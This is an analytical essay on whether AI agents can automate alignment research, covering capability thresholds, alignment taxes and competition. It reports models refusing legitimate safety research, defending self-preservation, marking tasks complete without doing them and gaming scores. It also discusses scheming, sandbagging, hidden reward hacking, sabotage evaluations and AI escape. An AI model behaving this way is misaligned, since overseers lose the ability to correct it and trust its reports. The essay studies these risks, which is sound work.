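How capable a system must be depends partly on how fast people want research to go. Doubling the pace means automating half the work. Leike told Filan that he hoped for thousands of years' worth of research every week. Even one thousand years a week is 52,000 times the normal pace, so agents would have to do about 99.998% of the work.

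In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike asks for a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. He thinks this would be enough, because if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher at their level can too. Carlsmith sets a higher bar, requiring his alignment MVP to match top experts on every cognitive task in the field.

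An agent that runs experiments very well but chooses them badly would fall short of Carlsmith's standard. Leike thinks it would still be a great help, because decisions that need research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. If they took 5% of the time, automating everything else would make research up to 20 times faster. But the time these decisions take is a poor measure of their importance, since choosing the wrong question can waste a month of well-run experiments.

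"Human level" is also a rather loose description. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the intelligence of these systems isn't directly comparable to human intelligence. A system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities without surpassing all of them. An agent might be worse than a good researcher at choosing experiments but much better at finding security holes in the computers it runs on, so keeping its research ability at human level wouldn't necessarily keep it safe.

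### The circularity objection

Leike's plan needs an AI system to help solve alignment, but people have to align that system first. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and argues that the plan works only if an automated researcher is easier to align than the superintelligence it is supposed to help align. If the two are equally hard to align, developers have gained nothing and now have two dangerous systems to align.

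OpenAI admitted in 2022 that any model good enough to contribute to this research might already be dangerous unless developers had aligned it well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares think this is in fact the situation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". Their argument has roughly these steps:

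1. Aligning a superintelligence is too hard for the best human minds, so an AI at merely human level would fail too. If it were honest, it would tell people so.
2. An AI that could succeed would therefore have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses.
3. Nobody should build such an AI, or trust its answers, before somebody has solved alignment.

Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can stay with weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that he sees no way for everyone to keep to safe, weak problems, and that failing on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal.

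Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, makes a related argument. One commenter summarised it as the claim that an AI smart enough to help with alignment is also smart enough to realise that it is misaligned, and so won't help. If this is right, the problem starts at a lower level of ability than Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because an agent could notice that its goals differ from its developers' long before it could align a superintelligence.

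Supporters of automating the research mostly dispute the first step in the book's argument. They say the first automated researcher only has to help align its successor, and that even weaker systems can add a great deal of labour to that task. But if the first step is correct, relying only on human researchers also fails, and the sensible course is not to build superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares conclude.

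Carlsmith agrees with part of the objection. He expects any AI capable of escaping human control to also be capable of top-level alignment research, if only because it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. A rogue AI that builds a more capable successor needs that successor to share its goals. So he thinks somebody will probably have an AI with the abilities of an alignment MVP for some period before any loss of control.

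This doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because such an AI might already be dangerous. But it makes ability less of an obstacle than motivation, since developers would have a system that can do the research and would need to get it to do so honestly. Carlsmith sees several ways they could succeed. The AI might not scheme, or developers might detect or prevent its scheming. They might also get good research out of an AI that is scheming, which he finds quite scary and which would probably require very good ways of judging the research. Reviewers often misjudge work on fuzzy tasks, so it would be a bad plan to depend on this last option.

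### Starting with a weaker system

Engineers solve many chicken-and-egg problems by starting with something simpler. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, and programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. To get started, they write a basic version in another language, then use that to compile the next version. Leike's chain of researchers could start the same way, with a weak system that developers align using today's methods.

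As agents do more of the work, it becomes harder for people to check. But supporters of this approach point out that agents also do more of the checking, so people need to establish trust directly only at the start.

One suggestion is to start with an agent that people can trust to carry out machine-learning projects that would take a researcher a year. If developers train it to follow instructions on such projects and then give it similar ones, it has no obvious reason to stop following instructions, because the work is not very new to it. Developers could then run a thousand copies, which together might achieve more than any human genius. It is unclear why a trustworthy agent would start wanting to take over just because there were a thousand copies of it.

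Critics answer that nobody has such an agent yet. The agents in both Anthropic experiments tried to cheat on much shorter tasks. An agent that could reliably do a year's worth of research would already be a large part of the solution, so the plan may depend on already having what it is supposed to produce.

They also doubt that success at one level of capability carries over to the next. A method that stops a model making up facts may do little to stop it flattering its users, and more capable systems may bring different problems. They compare alignment to computer security, where programmers keep patching holes while every new feature creates more. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI expected a fairly continuous transition to more capable systems, but similarly conceded that after a sudden jump, most lessons from earlier models might not be directly useful.

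Another worry is that an agent can't finish a year-long research project without solving problems that nobody foresaw, and an agent that reasons this flexibly might also ask why it is doing the project at all. Supporters accept that it might, but think it could decide either for or against continuing. The disagreement is largely about whether systems at around human level will scheme. In 2025 tests, researchers caught some models taking covert actions, and training reduced this behaviour without eliminating it. One of those researchers nevertheless agreed that "consistently scheming" was a poor description of the models.

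### Limiting what the agent can reach

Developers could also limit the harm a misaligned automated researcher can do, for instance by keeping it off the open internet, as Leike's proposal allows. OpenAI noted in 2022 that language models aren't independent agents by default, and that much alignment research consists of reading and writing text or code.

Researchers have since given their agents more access than this, including GPUs and, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the web. Empirical research is hard to do without some access of this kind. Even a perfect sandbox can't block the agent's main route to influence, which is the research itself. If people approve a method the agent recommends and use it to train the agent's successor, they carry any subtle flaw in that method out of the sandbox.

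Giving the system a limited goal might help too. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that "speed up alignment research" is easier to specify than "make humanity flourish", and that people can more easily judge the results. But it warns that a human-level system with only this goal might still look for resources or resist being switched off, since both would help it do the research.

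### When could people hand the work over?

As long as people supervise the research, they have some chance of catching a misaligned agent. They lose that chance at the point Carlsmith calls hand-off, which Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls passing the buck in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025).

To justify replacing human researchers with AI agents, developers would need evidence not only of good research results but that the agents are at least as good as the people they replace, including at recognising when a problem is beyond their ability. They would also need to know that the agents are trying, since a scheming agent might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. And the agents, along with every successor they helped to build, would have to remain trustworthy once people stopped checking. Developers can't observe this directly, because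 any test of it would itself be a check.

Carlsmith points out that people can supervise the research without making it wait for them, by evaluating the work as it comes out and stepping in only when they find a problem. But they have to find a serious problem before the agents have built too much on it.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is not yet good enough for AI systems to take over alignment research. It expects progress to require many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring, following people's intentions and aligning groups of agents. AI can help with these experiments, it says, but won't be enough to solve alignment on its own. It also warns against waiting for AI to solve the problem, because companies meanwhile keep giving their models higher-stakes work, including capability research.

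### How close current systems are

In January 2026, Leike wrote that a human-level automated alignment researcher was "in sight". *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude was by then writing almost all of his team's research code, whereas people had written most of it by hand in early 2025. Claude could also run standard evaluations and training jobs mostly by itself, and it did most of the transcript reading. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had been able to pass the team's interview testing job applicants' ability to come up with research ideas.

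Leike also reports an informal poll from late 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If 90 people with AI can do the work of 100 without it, each gets about 11% more done; if 75 can, each gets about 33% more done. These gains were valuable, but far from the doubling that sceptics thought possible with systems below human level.

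Agents have since beaten human researchers on problems whose solutions can be scored, but they haven't convinced expert reviewers on open-ended questions. Current systems are therefore clearly useful and very good at some parts of empirical research, but they haven't been shown to match Leike's team, which is his standard, or to meet Carlsmith's higher one.

Leike bases his case that Claude models are becoming more trustworthy mostly on automated audits, which work much like the Petri tests of small models. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still two months later. Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had found almost none since Sonnet 4.5. Leike was struck by how simple the corrections were, but added that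 it would be just as easy to train an equally capable but malicious Claude.

He calls the audits very imperfect, and they cover only models released up to the end of 2025. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well today's methods will work for that.

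### Do models sabotage safety research?

General audits don't show how a model would behave if asked to help change AI systems in ways it might object to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model played a research assistant at a leading AI company. It had to monitor, improve or change another AI model, for example by writing training data or summarising experimental results. The team chose some aims because earlier versions of the Claude models had reacted unusually to them. These included making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less quick to report suspected wrongdoing. Other aims were routine, such as improving a model's mathematics.

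In some versions, the assistant had to change itself. It worked alone in some and helped a user in others. In every task, it could deliberately do a bad job, which would leave the model being changed closer to the assistant's own values.

The researchers built the test on Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and simulating the tool responses. If the assistant being tested refused or suspected a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try something else. Petri alone often produced unrealistic situations, such as suspiciously convenient tools, so the team copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

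There was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small number of conversations, but when people reviewed a sample of them, all were false alarms. Usually the model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined the safety tasks, while Opus 4.1 did so much less often and GPT-5 hardly ever. The aim of the research affected refusals most. Whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model made no overall difference.

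Some of the reasons were about caution. The models said that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training, or that people should approve changes to a production model. Other reasons were objections to the research. The models often said that self-preservation was sometimes valid and worth keeping, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing when it saw fit.

When working alone, these two models often marked a task as complete without attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes did the work. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with the team's real research. It wouldn't format text describing the test scenarios, and it wouldn't help a researcher edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to the second request after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

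An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because people know about it and can do the work themselves. But it is a practical problem for this plan in particular, because an automated alignment researcher has to help make models less inclined to preserve themselves. If it refuses because it thinks self-preservation is worth keeping, that suggests its values may differ from its developers' on the very trait they need to change.

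### What a clean result can show

The absence of sabotage would be weaker evidence if the models knew they were being tested. On ordinary programming tasks, they could hardly tell the simulation from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, largely because these were much more sensitive than everyday programming. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, but say it would matter less if real work of this kind made models equally suspicious.

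When the models could reason before acting, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When they couldn't, the rates were 12.7% and 26.5%. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, though the team couldn't read its reasoning.

Even if the tests are perfectly realistic, a clean record doesn't rule out sabotage. If a model sabotages none of 300 independent tests, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would sabotage about 1,000 of 100,000 research tasks.

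A scheming model might also wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that testing would expose a schemer one time in five. A clean result should lower their estimate to about 8%. If testing would expose a schemer four times in five, the same result should lower it to about 2%. Developers therefore have more to gain from making the tests harder to recognise than from running more of them.

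Souly and colleagues describe their result as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, from a limited set of scenarios. They expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily, and companies have since released several such models. Developers also cannot yet rely on catching sabotage in the finished work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors mostly failed to tell sabotaged research from honest research.

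## How much capability can a safe automated researcher give up?

Developers can try to make an automated researcher safer by training it further, keeping it off the internet, or having monitors approve its code. Any of these may also make it slower or worse at research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that a system used for alignment research could lose a surprising amount of ability and still be worth having.

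### Three kinds of cost

Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the ability an aligned model loses compared with an unaligned version. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to use.

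OpenAI lost some performance and spent extra money and time when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training. Leike roughly guesses that the alignment work cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, and OpenAI later cut this to about three by reusing data and code. He warns against counting on more savings like this, because the old methods will stop working on more capable models and researchers will have to develop new ones.

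A lower test score doesn't tell a developer what the loss costs in practice. Leike therefore suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs, while in use, to get back to the unaligned model's performance:

performance tax = (computing the aligned model needs / computing the unaligned model needs) − 1

If the aligned model catches up only by writing two answers every time and submitting the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers per task on average, so the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this second case at 40%, apparently because he counts all four answers as extra.)

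### What more computing can repair

Suppose safety training lowers a model's success rate on coding tasks from 60% to 50%, and a program can check every answer. Out of 100 tasks, the model now solves 50 on the first attempt. If it retries 20 of the tasks it failed and half of those attempts succeed, it solves 60 in total, as many as before the safety training, using 20% more compute.

This works only if the failures are random. If the model fails the same 50 tasks every time, perhaps because the training removed knowledge it needs, no number of attempts will help. Running more copies also won't do much about consistent refusals like those Souly and colleagues found, because most copies of the model will refuse the same task.

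Even random errors can greatly slow a long project. Suppose an experiment takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of such experiments. At 98% it finishes 13%, so it needs almost three times as many attempts. At 95% it finishes only 0.6% and needs about 62 times as many, although its accuracy on single steps is just four percentage points lower. These figures are a worst case, because agents can avoid much of this loss by testing their work as they go. But a small drop on a short benchmark could still mean much slower research.

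### Why a large tax might be affordable

Leike would tolerate a high performance tax mainly because an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete for customers. It doesn't matter much if a less safe system could do the same work for less money, as long as people can pay for the work they need. How much extra they can afford depends on how much work there is.

Each new generation of AI systems may require a fixed amount of new alignment work. If that work would cost 1% as much as developing the new system when there is no tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. But the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next. If the work needed ten times as much computing in one generation and that multiplier doubled with each later generation, its cost would rise from 10% of development costs to 20%, 40% and then 80%.

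Alternatively, researchers might need to find only one solution that works for systems of any capability. They would then only have to raise enough money to find it in time. The tax would make them fail only if it pushed the cost above what they could raise.

Leike concludes that "a 10x or even 100x performance tax could be acceptable", depending on the numbers, though 100x would be acceptable only if they were favourable. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next system without the tax, a 100x tax would make it as expensive as the system itself.

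For some projects, though, it looks affordable even now. The weak-to-strong experiment cost about $18,000, and a large AI company could pay a hundred times that. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing than capability experiments, but that this could change quickly if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models and researchers had to test other ways of pretraining.

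Delays are harder to fix with money. Leike thinks the time-to-deployment tax still matters for automated research, because if alignment falls behind, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which he expects to be very difficult to coordinate. A performance tax doesn't have to cause a delay if agents can use the extra computing in parallel, with a hundred copies each trying a different idea. But if every experiment depends on the result of the one before, a hundredfold tax would lengthen the five-day weak-to-strong run to 500 days.

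Slower agents would probably still do well on problems with quick, automatic scores. In their main experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues found that the best score had reached about 80% of its final value once the agents had tried a quarter of the methods, so agents that tried only a quarter as many would presumably have scored about as well. In one of the week-long runs on larger models, the winning method came 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions was better. However, an agent with worse ideas, rather than fewer, might level off at a lower score.

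### Can selection make up for worse ideas?

Suppose that one idea in a thousand is good and an agent proposes 1,000 independent ideas. The chance that at least one of them is good is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If safety measures halve the agent's success rate, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 39%. Proposing 2,000 ideas instead of 1,000 brings it back to 63%. This doubles the cost (a 100% tax), which is easily affordable when an idea costs a few dollars.

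Somebody still has to recognise the good ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reviewer will accept on average 0.9 good ones and about 10 bad ones, so about 8% of the accepted ideas are good. If the agent's success rate halves, that share falls to about 4%, and proposing more ideas doesn't raise it. The table shows what happens when an agent proposes more ideas to make up for a lower success rate.

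| Share of ideas that are good | Ideas proposed | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

If a person needs a week to check each accepted idea properly, the first row takes 11 weeks of work, the third almost two years and the last about 19 years. More computing has restored the supply of good ideas, but people now have to spend more time checking accepted ideas, and their time was already scarce. To avoid this, the reviewer must be more selective as the agent gets worse. A tenfold loss requires a reviewer who accepts only one bad idea in 1,000, and a hundredfold loss one in 10,000.

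An automatic test that agents can repeat on fresh data might achieve such low error rates, but a reviewer with the kind of blind spot Bowkis and colleagues describe probably can't. So Leike's tolerance for a large tax seems reasonable for problems that can be scored accurately, but much less reasonable for conceptual research, where selection is weakest.

### Which abilities could it do without?

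Not every ability is equally useful for research, and giving up some of them might make a system safer. Carlsmith thinks a scheming AI needs long-term goals, the ability to plan for them, and situational awareness (knowing what it is and what is going on around it). He doubts that an agent working on an interpretability project needs much situational awareness. It might not need long-term goals either. Alignment research has a long-term aim, but each agent could work on short tasks and get its reward when it finishes one.

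Carlsmith applies this even to judging long-term plans. A person could spend five minutes assessing whether a plan would work, in exchange for a piece of candy, without caring whether anyone carries it out. But in his replies to commenters, he says it is better to assume that the systems will have to make and pursue coherent long-term plans.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what developers can remove. In a remark quoted by Carlsmith, he says that an AI trying to solve alignment has to understand AI design, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. He adds that language models are already very good at human psychology. The same knowledge would help an AI escape or manipulate people, so a developer who removed it to make the system safe might also leave the system unable to do alignment research.

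How serious this is probably depends on the project. An agent that works on sycophancy needs little knowledge of computer security, while one that designs sandboxes needs a lot. Developers could give different agents different knowledge, though an agent that had to judge the safety of a whole system might need most of it at once.

Limiting an agent's access may hurt its performance less than limiting its knowledge. Chen and colleagues repeated their search for sycophancy methods without some of the agents' resources and compared the best result after 150 methods. With everything available, the agents closed 23.3% of the safety headroom. They closed 29.4% with a survey of earlier research but no internet, and 20.7% with neither the survey nor the internet. When they had internet access but couldn't see one another's results, they closed 17.1%.

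These gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the ranking could easily change. Still, these results show no sign that keeping agents offline hurt their performance once they had the survey. If this holds up, developers could deny the system open internet access, as Leike suggests, with almost no loss of performance, at least on well-studied problems. Preventing agents from communicating might reduce performance more, since they couldn't build on one another's work.

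### What safety training has cost so far

The ten-failure study also measured how safety training affected the models that the agents were correcting. These models were not research agents, but an automated researcher would presumably go through similar training.

Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after training on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a length limit. General-knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. The method targeting reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points, and the one targeting social bias lowered it by 5 points.

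Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. All ten still passed the ability check, which rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

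Requiring that intervals not overlap is also stricter than an ordinary test for a difference between two scores. For a model that starts at 60% on 200 prompts, the ordinary test would detect a drop of about 10 points. If training had no real effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, because some of the methods were tested on the same model and all of them on the same prompts, but the loss is very probably real.

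It also happened even though about 63% of the methods that agents proposed included a measure to preserve the model's general ability, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model or some ordinary instruction data mixed into the training. These measures are similar to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT. A loss in instruction-following would matter for an automated researcher, which has to run experiments as specified and stay within the limits people set.

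Safety training can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. In the week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how much of the possible improvement each submission achieved across ten safety problems. The best submission overall scored 48.0 out of 100, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused harmless requests too readily. Its over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.02, which was based on the untrained model. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two also failed the over-refusal check.

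Those refusals could be a problem even in an automated researcher, which has no customers. Chen and colleagues point out that refusing more is the easiest way to look safer, and it doesn't make a researcher's results any more honest. Alignment researchers also work with jailbreaks, deceptive answers and harmful requests all the time, so a model that refuses too readily might refuse to do much of the research.

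Keeping an agent's reasoning readable could also reduce its capability. Monitors can catch some cheating because agents write about it in their reasoning. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against expressing bad intentions in its reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking without removing it. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative may therefore have to avoid that kind of training, and they may also have to give up faster forms of reasoning that people can't read.

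*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests training automated researchers so that their reasoning and outputs reveal more of what they are doing, but it does not measure how much capability they would lose. Developers could use Leike's definition to measure the loss by giving the same research tasks to an agent trained this way and an unrestricted one, then comparing how much computing power each needs to reach the same result.

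### Can safety training make a model more capable?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some alignment methods make a system more capable than it would be without them. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. All the leading AI companies have adopted this method, and the essay suggests they did so because it makes models more useful rather than out of concern about catastrophic risk. Leike gives the example of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose answers people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

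The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. The losses in the ten-failure study fit this pattern, because its models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. A model large enough to do research might lose less, but size doesn't guarantee this. In the week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the four submissions with the highest safety scores had all become worse at grade-school mathematics.

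Whether the tax is negative also depends on which model is the baseline. One commenter on the essay notes that the people who rate a model's answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and argues that the model would probably be at least as capable if they rewarded only helpfulness. So the tax can be negative compared with a raw pretrained model but positive compared with a model trained only to be helpful. The second comparison matters more for an automated researcher, since nobody would choose a raw pretrained model for the job.

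Another commenter adds that alignment research could make AI more useful on average even if the easiest safe system is still harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. A negative tax on today's methods would then be weak evidence about the tax on aligning a much more capable system.

Some safety training, though, should improve an automated researcher's work enough to offset any capability it loses. Arcadia Impact's agents resubmitted the same work in the hope of a lucky score, which was misbehavior and also wasted attempts. Training that made such agents honest about their results would probably make them better researchers too.

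### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Safety measures that reduce an automated researcher's ability may leave it less capable than the system it has to align. In an early study, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this situation by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the checkpoint scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

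The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together, and its score came from Petri audits instead of public benchmarks. The evaluator rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. To keep the trial fast and inexpensive, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent new training methods.

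Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the checkpoint scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That solution used about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. By contrast, developers of open models used about 300,000 human or automated preference comparisons for Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat.

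This is a promising result for all three of Leike's taxes. Sonnet 5 needed little data and less than three days, and it had to avoid some of the side effects that make a model less useful. It had presumably also been through Anthropic's safety training, so any ability it lost in that training did not prevent it from doing the work.

The comparison with the released model is rather generous to Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same ten failures that the researchers used to report its results, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that the result therefore doesn't apply to alignment overall. The comparison of dataset sizes is also rough, because the checkpoint had already received some alignment training and the two open models had to learn much more than how to avoid ten failures.

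A gap of two points is also too small to show how much capability a researcher can give up. The trial is evidence that a model can help correct another that is about as capable as itself, or slightly more so. It doesn't test a researcher that is much less capable than its target, or a target capable enough to hide its faults from the audit. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the researcher's ability either, so a much weaker model might have done equally well by filling in the same simple templates. Repeating the trial with weaker and weaker researchers would show where the results start to get worse, which would answer Leike's question more directly than any measurement of lost benchmark points.

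### Do other AI systems pay the same tax?

In a discussion of his essay, Carlsmith considers the objection that AI systems doing alignment research are subject to an alignment tax, a loss of capability from being made safe, while systems trying to take over are not. If so, a system might become able to take over before a safe one could do top-level alignment research.

Carlsmith's answer depends on what the tax consists of. If it is the extra effort needed to become more capable without losing one's goals, a rogue AI has to make that effort too when it builds a successor. If it consists of restrictions that people impose, such as monitoring, a rogue AI that escapes is no longer subject to them, and he grants that this would be an advantage. But it would first have to escape while still under those restrictions.

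The objection also applies, less strongly, to AI systems that do capability research. They need some of the same training, since an agent that games its tests is of little use for improving AI systems either. A company may also monitor them in much the same way. Alignment and capability research probably differ most in how carefully people have to check the results, because a flawed safety argument may do far more harm than a failed capability experiment. Alignment researchers would then have to do much more checking, even if the agents in both fields were equally capable.

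## Must it compete, in the market or with capability research?

Leike would accept a large loss of ability in an automated alignment researcher, mainly because it doesn't have to attract customers. But even without customers, it needs computing power that other teams want. It also has to do its work before a rival releases a more capable system, and keep up with the AI systems that do capability research.

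### A researcher without customers

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* explains why safety measures that reduce a model's performance are hard to sustain in a commercial product. If several companies have equally capable pretrained models and one makes its model safer but less capable, customers who care about the lost ability can move to a rival. Businesses whose software sends requests to a model over the internet can switch especially easily. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could lose a company a lot of customers in the long run.

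Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The measures interfered with some legitimate uses, and more people adopted the competitors. He points out that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

A company without competitors would still have reasons to avoid the alignment tax. Customers pay less for a less capable model, and for each day it spends on alignment, the company loses a day of sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version.

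These pressures are much weaker for a system that only the company's own researchers use. Leike adds that alignment progress shouldn't be a competition, because everyone benefits from better-aligned AI and companies should share what they learn. If another company's agents find a better method first and that company publishes it, a company with slower agents can use it.

### Who pays for the safer version?

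So far, automated alignment researchers have mostly been ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. If a company builds a safety measure into such a model, every customer gets it, and competition limits how much ability the company will give up for it. The alternative is a separate research version, which somebody has to pay for.

Applying a safety measure only to a separate research version of a model could cost much less than applying it to the product. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for customers and $100 million on agents that do alignment research. A safety measure that makes a model use 50% more computing would cost $5 billion a year in the product, but only $50 million in a research version. The company would also have to train and test this version. That might be cheap if it only needed some extra training at the end. If ordinary pretraining turned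 out to produce scheming models, the company might have to pretrain the research version separately, which could cost about as much as developing another product.

Many safety measures don't require a separate version of the model. Sandboxes and AI monitors like those in Anthropic's experiments may slow down the research, but customers never notice them. Leike's argument is therefore stronger for restrictions on what a model can do or reach than for changes to the model itself.

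A company may want its public product to be cautious about requests to change an AI system's values, so using that product for research may also lead to more refusals like those Souly and colleagues found. A research version might therefore need to be less cautious in some respects and more cautious in others.

Companies also use models internally before they sell them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. An unreleased model does not have to compete for customers, but capability researchers can still use it. If it is more able than the version that alignment researchers consider safe, the alignment team will be tempted to use it too. The safer version may then have to compete for users inside the company, unless managers require people to use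 it.

### Computing and staff inside the company

A performance tax matters more if the alignment team has a fixed budget. Leike's calculation assumes that the company will pay for the extra computing. If it won't, a system that needs ten times as much computing does a tenth of the research. The same computers could also train the next product or run agents that improve it, and that work brings in money.

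In 2023, OpenAI tried to settle this in advance by promising its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That is a smaller commitment than 20% of all its computing power. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

The team apparently didn't get even the computing power it was promised. When Leike left in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The exact shortfall is hard to establish, partly because OpenAI's public promise didn't include a yearly amount.

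A recent figure for alignment's share of computing would be more useful than an old promise, but one is hard to find in the companies' disclosures. In 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR a great deal of internal data. The public summary lists headcount, computing for different kinds of training, and spending on AI agents, but no separate figure for alignment research.

Carlsmith says alignment research could run short of money and the attention of a company's leaders, as well as computing. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train an agent on and few experts to judge the agent's output. He says he has no clever answer to these practical problems.

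### Can a company afford to wait?

A company that takes longer to align its models may fall behind its rivals. If it is six months ahead and spends three extra months making its next model safe, it will still be three months ahead. If it is only one month ahead, the same delay will put it two months behind.

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 addresses roughly this problem. The company had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

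A reasonable argument for this condition is that a pause may not make anyone safer if a less careful company overtakes the one that stops. But the condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the most reason to hurry. It also means an automated alignment researcher won't necessarily get more time if its work isn't finished.

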